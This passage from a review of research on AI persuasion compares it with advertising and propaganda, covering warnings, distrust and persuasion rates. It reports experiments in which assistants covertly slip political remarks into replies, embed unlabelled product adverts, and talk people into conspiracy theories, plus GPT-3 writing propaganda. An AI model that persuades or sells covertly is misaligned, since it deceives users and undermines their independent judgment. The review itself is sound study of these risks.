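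General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 more among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't. That difference could be chance, and the confidence interval rules out an extra fall of more than about 2.4 points. The warning therefore seems to have made people wary of the conversation they were having without making them much warier of AI in general. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message reduced trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD, a small but statistically significant drop.

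This general warning worked where DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note did not, perhaps because the warning suggested that somebody might want to manipulate the reader, while the note described bias as a leftover flaw that designers try to remove. Older research on forewarning (covered in the next section) also found that people resist when they recognise an intention to persuade. But the two studies differed in topic as well as wording, since one dealt with correcting mistaken beliefs about economics and the other with arguments about political questions on which many people have settled values. Only an experiment that tested both messages with the same conversations could show that the mention of motives makes the difference.

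### Do warnings also weaken accurate information?

A warning is most useful if it makes people resist misleading arguments but not accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand could not test whether warnings do this, because they chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. If a warning weakens accurate and misleading arguments equally, it makes people harder to persuade but no better at telling the two apart.

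DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives some reason to worry, because they had told ChatGPT to remain truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. The people who resisted it because of its supposed politics were therefore mostly holding on to a mistake. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's message accused ChatGPT of party bias, while Orchinik and Rand's warned about motives, and that kind of warning might leave people more open to good evidence. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning before an AI either debunks or promotes a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand say future work should study both conspiracy beliefs and socially useful persuasion.

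Warnings also made no difference in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment. Some people learned about the writing assistant's bias before they began and others immediately afterwards, but their opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The warning's wording may matter, but press accounts disagree about it. Dolan describes an explicit warning about bias, while Science News compares it to the disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

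A writing assistant may also persuade people through what they write with its help. Someone who has just written three sentences against the death penalty may infer that they oppose it, or may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote. Doubting the assistant would do little to stop either process, because the words now seem to be the person's own. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The team wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each suggestion.

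### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who distrusted an assistant argued with it instead of ignoring it. The researchers had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative. People who had seen the strongest message about party bias wrote and argued more than people who had seen no such message, and were not measurably more dismissive.

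Arguing may have helped participants keep their opinions, or those who argued may have already decided not to change them. The researchers randomly assigned the message but not the arguing, so they can't tell which. Arguing also has risks, because it gives the assistant another chance to reply, and the assistant can usually produce more facts than the user. When consultants challenged GPT-4's business advice, it responded with more persuasion.

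In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people who rejected every suggestion from the assistant still moved towards its view. They had to read each suggestion to reject it, but they didn't have to argue against it. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. His habit resembles the procedure in experiments where people answer a question before seeing advice, but neither of the Williams-Ceci experiments tested whether it protects people from a slanted writing tool.

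### Leaving

Velez and colleagues argue that secret persuasion would hurt companies, because users who notice it might leave. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction were less willing to recommend it to a friend and less willing to keep using it. Both ratings were lower by 0.11 SD, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

They did not act on this during the experiment. They sent about as many messages as people with an ordinary assistant (4 fewer each over the eight weeks, which could be chance), trusted the platform about as much, and were equally likely to complete the final survey. The researchers were paying everyone for regular use, so leaving would have cost them money. Commercial chatbots usually don't pay users to stay, but leaving one can also be inconvenient because it may hold their past conversations or be built into their work. The experiment therefore gives only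 weak evidence about how many customers a company would lose.

A company that argued more forcefully might lose more users. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages whose original replies included a hidden remark about basic income, and generated a new reply to each under an instruction to persuade openly. A separate model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the original replies 0.41 SD higher than the new ones. The gap was 0.76 SD where the new reply mentioned basic income. No user compared the replies, but the predicted preferences suggest that an assistant that keeps changing the subject to politics would be annoying as well as conspicuous.

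Outside auditors could help people detect hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that an assistant can persuade people only through its replies, so auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers change. An auditor can compare thousands of answers, whereas a user sees one conversation at a time and has no neutral version to compare it with.

### Who resists?

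Of the traits that might protect people from AI persuasion, distrust of AI has the most support. Orchinik and Rand based their warning partly on earlier findings by Costello, Lin and their colleagues that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. Those findings are correlations, and people who distrust AI may also be more stubborn or more sceptical in general. The warning experiments are better evidence that suspicion itself matters, because they assigned the warnings at random. In the eight-week experiment, the views of people who trusted the platform beforehand moved 0.060 SD and those of the others moved 0.021 SD, but the difference could be due to chance.

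Knowing or caring about politics does not clearly help. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had voters discuss a policy with a language model and found that they moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own position. The effect did not vary with people's interest in politics, how much news they followed or how familiar they were with language models. The researchers had expected it to. (When the same models talked without any steering, they had no detectable effect.)

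It is unclear how well firm opinions protect people from AI persuasion. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation may have moved people with extreme views on basic income less than people near the middle, but this result depended on how the researchers calculated it. Supporters of the policy moved further than opponents (0.42 SD against 0.22 SD), and nobody knows whether the people, the arguments or the subject caused the difference.

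Other studies examined who responds to a label or warning rather than who resists persuasion. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, older people reacted somewhat more negatively to a message when it was attributed to an AI instead of a human expert, while education, party and experience with AI made no measurable difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their messages about political bias worked about equally well regardless of how partisan people were, whether they trusted AI, or whether they claimed to know the topic.

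Part of the problem is sample size. When researchers split a sample into two equal groups and compare the effect in each, the uncertainty of the difference is about twice that of the overall effect:

standard error of the difference ≈ 2 × standard error of the overall effect

The hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, with a standard error of 0.018. If the sample were split in half, the difference between the effects in the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.036, so it would have to be roughly 0.07 SD, twice the whole effect, to be statistically significant. Studies of open persuasion found larger effects, but most of them also recruited only enough people to measure the average effect. All of these studies could easily have failed to detect a trait that made people somewhat harder to persuade.

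## Are people better at resisting advertising and propaganda than AI?

Most adults have dealt with adverts, salespeople and election campaigns all their lives, but with AI assistants for only a few years. If resistance comes with practice, they should be better at resisting the older kinds of persuasion. In most experiments, adverts persuade people less than AI conversations do, but practice is only one of several possible reasons.

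### Learning to recognise a pitch

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people form ideas over the years about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. A shopper who hears that only two coats are left may recognise an attempt to hurry them and discount the claim, but still buy the coat. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, most studies find that this knowledge makes people view marketers' actions less favourably, but the results vary considerably.

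Knowing how persuasion works helps only if people notice that somebody is trying to persuade them. Adverts styled as news articles make this hard. In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception* (2019), Amazeen and Wojdynski showed 738 US adults an advert of this kind, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. That is no better than users' record at spotting slanted AI assistants, so experience with adverts doesn't seem to help much when an advert looks like something else.

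Labels help people recognise sponsored content as advertising, but have less effect on what they think of the brand. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 datasets on labels for product placements, sponsored blog posts and similar material. Labels raised recognition by about half a standard deviation (a correlation of 0.26) and lowered opinions of the brand by about a fifth of one (−0.11). They had no measurable effect on intention to buy. Labels that used the word "advertising" raised recognition more, and labels informed adults better than children.

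These labels tell readers that somebody paid for the content, which the ineffective "written by AI" labels did not.

### What forewarning and inoculation achieve

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled experiments in which researchers warned people that a message against their own view was coming. In 17 studies, warned people were 0.38 SD less persuaded than people who heard the same message without a warning. The effect was similar whether the warning mentioned only the intention to persuade (0.45 SD) or only the topic and the side (0.42 SD). The same was true of the warnings about AI that Orchinik and Rand tested.

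The average combines very different results for different topics. Six experiments compared topics that would soon affect the participants with topics that wouldn't. In some, students heard that their university would introduce new exams either right away or years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 SD on topics that would soon affect participants and by 0.01 SD on the others. Wood and Quinn think people who care about a topic use the warning as a cue to think of counterarguments. A warning might therefore help someone resist an AI assistant's arguments about their rent, but do little against its arguments about a policy they have never considered.

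Warnings can temporarily backfire. When researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had already moved 0.37 SD towards the message's position. The shift happened mainly on topics they cared little about, and it largely disappeared if they heard that the message had been cancelled. Wood and Quinn suggest that people give way in advance so that they won't feel gullible later.

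These experiments are old, and the message always came within 15 minutes of the warning, so they provide no evidence about whether one warning would protect a person through months of using an AI assistant.

Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people practice at resisting persuasion. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire exposed people to weak versions of an argument against something they believed, and found that they could then better resist a stronger attack. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) put the average benefit at 0.43 SD compared with no treatment, about the same as the benefit of a warning.

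Researchers have since turned inoculation into online games that teach players the techniques used in fake news. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of these games and found that players became more likely to call any news item false, including true ones. The games changed this tendency (the criterion, c) more than players' ability to tell true news from false (sensitivity, d′). Inoculating people against AI persuasion could also make them distrust good information, which assistants give far more often than bad.

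### How much do adverts and campaigns move people?

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 presidential campaign adverts during the 2016 US election. Across 59 experiments, 34,000 people watched either one or two campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then answered a short survey. The campaign adverts moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could have been due to chance.

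Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect conceals large effects on some people or from some adverts, as political scientists often suspect. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The largest favourable result for any advert in a single week was 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*. With only one or two thousand participants a week, a few results that size can occur by chance.

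Field experiments on real campaigns find even less persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies of letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They then ran nine experiments with a door-to-door canvassing organisation, and the average effect was again zero. Conversation alone is therefore not enough to change votes, at least when a canvasser is talking to a voter who already has a party. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on vote shares from adverts that voters saw more than 1.1 million times.

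Kalla and Broockman attribute the zero effect partly to what voters already know. By election day, the news has given voters most of the information a campaign could offer, and most people choose by the party label on the ballot. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters can't choose by party label. They also changed minds when they contacted voters many months before a general election, but those effects faded before anyone voted.

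Commercial adverts have a mixed record too. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) review decades of market tests in *Persuasion* and report that many adverts had no detectable effect on sales. In the 1960s the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising across markets and found that sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so it cut its spending in most markets. Adverts work better on people who don't know the product. One extra television advert a week for a new yoghurt had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on people who had never bought it, and about a fifth of that effect on people who had.

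Resistance only partly explains these small effects, because people who ignore an advert or already agreed with it also add nothing to the measured effect. To compare media fairly, researchers need to account for both groups.

### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Gentzkow do this with the persuasion rate, which estimates how many of the people who received a message and weren't already convinced changed their behaviour:

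persuasion rate = change in outcome ÷ (change in exposure × share not already convinced)

In one example, a campaign posts reminders to vote and turnout rises by only 1 percentage point. But if 10% of people received the reminder and 80% of them would have voted anyway, it persuaded 0.01 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%, of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

For a real case, canvassers in New Haven raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2% although they reached only 27.9% of the people they meant to visit. The rate is 0.024 ÷ (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6%. The table gives some of the other rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated. (For votes, their calculation also allows for changes in turnout.)

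| Message | Behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cards posted to voters in New Haven, 1998 | Voting at all | 1.0% |
| *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | Intending to vote for Gore | 2.0% |
| *Denver Post* endorsement of Gore, 2000 | Intending to vote for Gore | 6.5% |
| Independent Russian television station NTV, 1999 | Voting for parties opposed to Putin | 7.7% |
| Fox News arriving on local cable, 1996–2000 | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
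| Ten free weeks of the *Washington Post*, 2005 | Voting Democratic, by people's own report | About 20% |

Television and newspapers can evidently persuade a fair number of people who didn't already agree with them. Fox News raised the Republican vote by less than half a percentage point, but few people gained access to it and watched it, so it had a considerable effect on those who did.

The *New York Times* and *Denver Post* endorsements suggest that readers take the source into account. Readers expected the *Times* to back the Democrat, but the *Post*'s choice surprised them and so gave them more information. Openly partisan American newspapers had no significant effect on Republicans' share of the vote between 1869 and 1928. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that voters can filter out a newspaper's declared bias, but not bias in a medium that claims to be objective.

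These rates are rough. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people a message persuades to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

### The rate for an AI assistant

The experiment by Velez and colleagues supplies most of the numbers needed to calculate persuasion rates for their eight weeks of hidden remarks and their single open conversation. Suppose that 40% of people would have voted the AI's way on basic income without any persuasion:

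hidden persuasion: 0.01 ÷ (0.51 × 0.60) ≈ 3%

open conversation: 0.21 ÷ (1.00 × 0.60) = 35%

The 40% is an assumption, and probably too high, because the AI argued against each person's initial position. If only 20% already agreed, the open conversation's rate would be about 26%, still more than ten times the other rate of about 2.5%.

Sampling error matters more for the estimate of hidden persuasion. The 95% confidence interval for its one-point effect corresponds to persuasion rates from −5% to 12%, so the hidden remarks may have persuaded nobody, or may have worked about as well on the people they reached as Fox News did.

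### Comparing like with like

The 35% for the open conversation and the 11.6% for Fox News do not show that AI is three times as persuasive. The 35% comes from people who took part in a paid conversation and gave their opinion as soon as it ended. The Fox News figure comes from real votes, up to four years after the channel arrived. Researchers have long found larger effects in survey experiments than in the field, whatever the medium.

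In survey experiments, AI has shifted views more than adverts have. The open conversation moved views on basic income by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times the 0.049 points for an average campaign advert. This comparison is unfair to the adverts, though, because they were about two of the most famous people in the country, whereas most people seldom think about basic income.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues are a closer match because their models argued about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The models moved likely voters who supported the opposing candidate by 1.5 to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. The average effect of an advert in 2016, converted to the same scale, was about 1.2 points. By this comparison, the AI's effect was between slightly larger and about three times as large, and the AI also had much more time to make its case. A good part of the apparent tenfold advantage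 therefore comes from the difference in subject.

Field evidence shows no clear advantage for AI over ordinary campaigning. The hidden AI persuasion may not have changed any votes on basic income, whereas Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigning has some effect on ballot measures, the closest equivalent among campaigns. A field experiment with more forceful AI persuasion might give a different result if people kept using the assistant.

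### Are people harder to fool than they seem?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier treats the weak record of mass persuasion as evidence that people are good at evaluating what others tell them. He argues that they compare a claim with what they already believe, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. If people accepted whatever they heard, in his view, others would have exploited them so badly that they would soon have stopped listening to anyone.

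Mercier also argues that propaganda works mainly by telling people what they were already inclined to believe. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) partly supports him. Once the Nazis controlled the radio, their broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and reduced support for the Nazis' message in places without one. But the effects in both kinds of places suggest that listeners did not simply ignore the broadcasts.

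Mercier thinks most people who profess bizarre beliefs hold them loosely. For example, many people said they believed a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child-abuse ring, but very few did anything about it beyond leaving a bad review.

Some experiments fit Mercier's account poorly. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it seem truer even to people who knew better. Propaganda has also done terrible damage without persuading most of the people who heard it. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive an extremist radio station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 genocide to the broadcasts. Mercier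 could reply that the radio mobilised people who were already willing, but an AI that did the same could also cause great harm.

AI persuasion is a good test of Mercier's argument. He expects people to change their minds when they hear good reasons, so his argument can explain why AI models talk people out of conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues also found that the models can talk people into conspiracy theories, which is harder to reconcile with his argument. But the participants lacked two of the defences Mercier describes, since they had few firm beliefs to check the arguments against and no easy way to tell whether the AI meant well. People may be quite good at evaluating a neighbour's claims and still be poor at evaluating forty unfamiliar facts from a machine.

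### What an assistant has that an advert lacks

An AI assistant doesn't have to win people's attention the way a door-to-door fundraiser does, because users start the conversation. In one fundraising campaign that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, only 36.3% of households opened the door. But users of an assistant also choose the topic. This severely limits a company that wants to promote a policy users don't ask about, but hardly limits one that wants to sell running shoes, because people ask assistants which ones to buy.

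Users also can't see the sponsor behind an assistant's recommendation. A television advert comes in a break between programmes and a campaign leaflet has the candidate's name on it, but a slanted recommendation from an assistant has the same typeface and tone as an honest one. Wood and Quinn give the example of a telephone salesperson whose overly friendly greeting puts the listener on guard. Assistants are friendly to everyone about everything, so their friendliness can't serve as a warning.

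People defend their views partly by thinking of objections, which an AI assistant can answer and an advert can't. If someone reading a leaflet in favour of basic income thinks it would make people lazy, that objection goes unanswered, but if they type it into a chat, the assistant will reply with studies. It is less certain how much this adds to persuasion, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short message had most of the effect of a conversation.

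Of the ways AI differs from advertising and propaganda, its usefulness may be the hardest to defend against. People can distrust billboards without losing anything, because few depend on them for help with their work. If they distrust an AI assistant, they lose its good advice along with the bad. Users also have reason to trust something that has helped them before. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a good record made people more willing to follow the adviser's next answer, even when it was wrong.

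People can fail to discount advice from a useful source that has an interest of its own. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report research on stock analysts whose employers also did banking business with the companies they rated. These analysts recommended buying so often that investors should have more or less ignored them. Professional investors did, but individual investors followed the advice, although they could have found out about the conflict of interest.

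### Adverts inside chatbots

A company can place an advert next to an assistant's answer, much like an advert on a page of search results. It can also have the model write the advert into the answer, which is more like the sponsored article that nine in ten readers failed to recognise as advertising.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the second kind in *GenAI Advertising*. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies, and assigned 179 people to a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. Participants had trouble detecting the adverts, and rated the replies with unlabelled adverts more highly, perhaps because a specific product seemed more helpful than general advice. Once they knew about the adverts, they found them manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

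Friestad and Wright would predict this result, since people could use what they know about selling only after they learned that they were being sold something. The experiment was small, and it measured what people noticed and thought rather than what they bought. If labels in chatbots work like those in the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, they may annoy users without preventing most sales.

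Selling products through an assistant may also be easier than changing political views. A person asking for a hotel in Lisbon usually has no loyalty to any hotel and will book one anyway, so the assistant only has to influence which one they choose.

### Propaganda written by AI

Propagandists can also use a language model to write articles and publish them under invented names. Readers of these articles never talk to an AI, so experiments with the articles directly compare machine-written and human-written propaganda.

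*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran with articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote to make the same points. In a survey of 8,221 US adults, 24.4% of people who hadn't read an article on a claim agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When people improved the instructions to the model and threw out its weaker articles, the rest were about as persuasive as the originals.

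Everyone in the reading groups saw an article, so the persuasion rates are simple to calculate. They were 30% for the human propaganda and 25% for GPT-3's. For the open conversation about basic income, the rate was 26% to 35%, depending on how many people already agreed. A single article by a human propagandist, with no replies or personalization, was roughly as persuasive as a conversation with a much newer AI. The topics and questions differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But it suggests that people aren't especially good at resisting human propaganda either, if they read it to the end and know little about the subject.

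Outside a survey, most people never open the article. GPT-3 made articles cheaper for propagandists to write, but it didn't solve that problem. A small team could use it to produce many versions of an article under many names, and readers who saw the same claim in several places might mistake it for independent confirmation.
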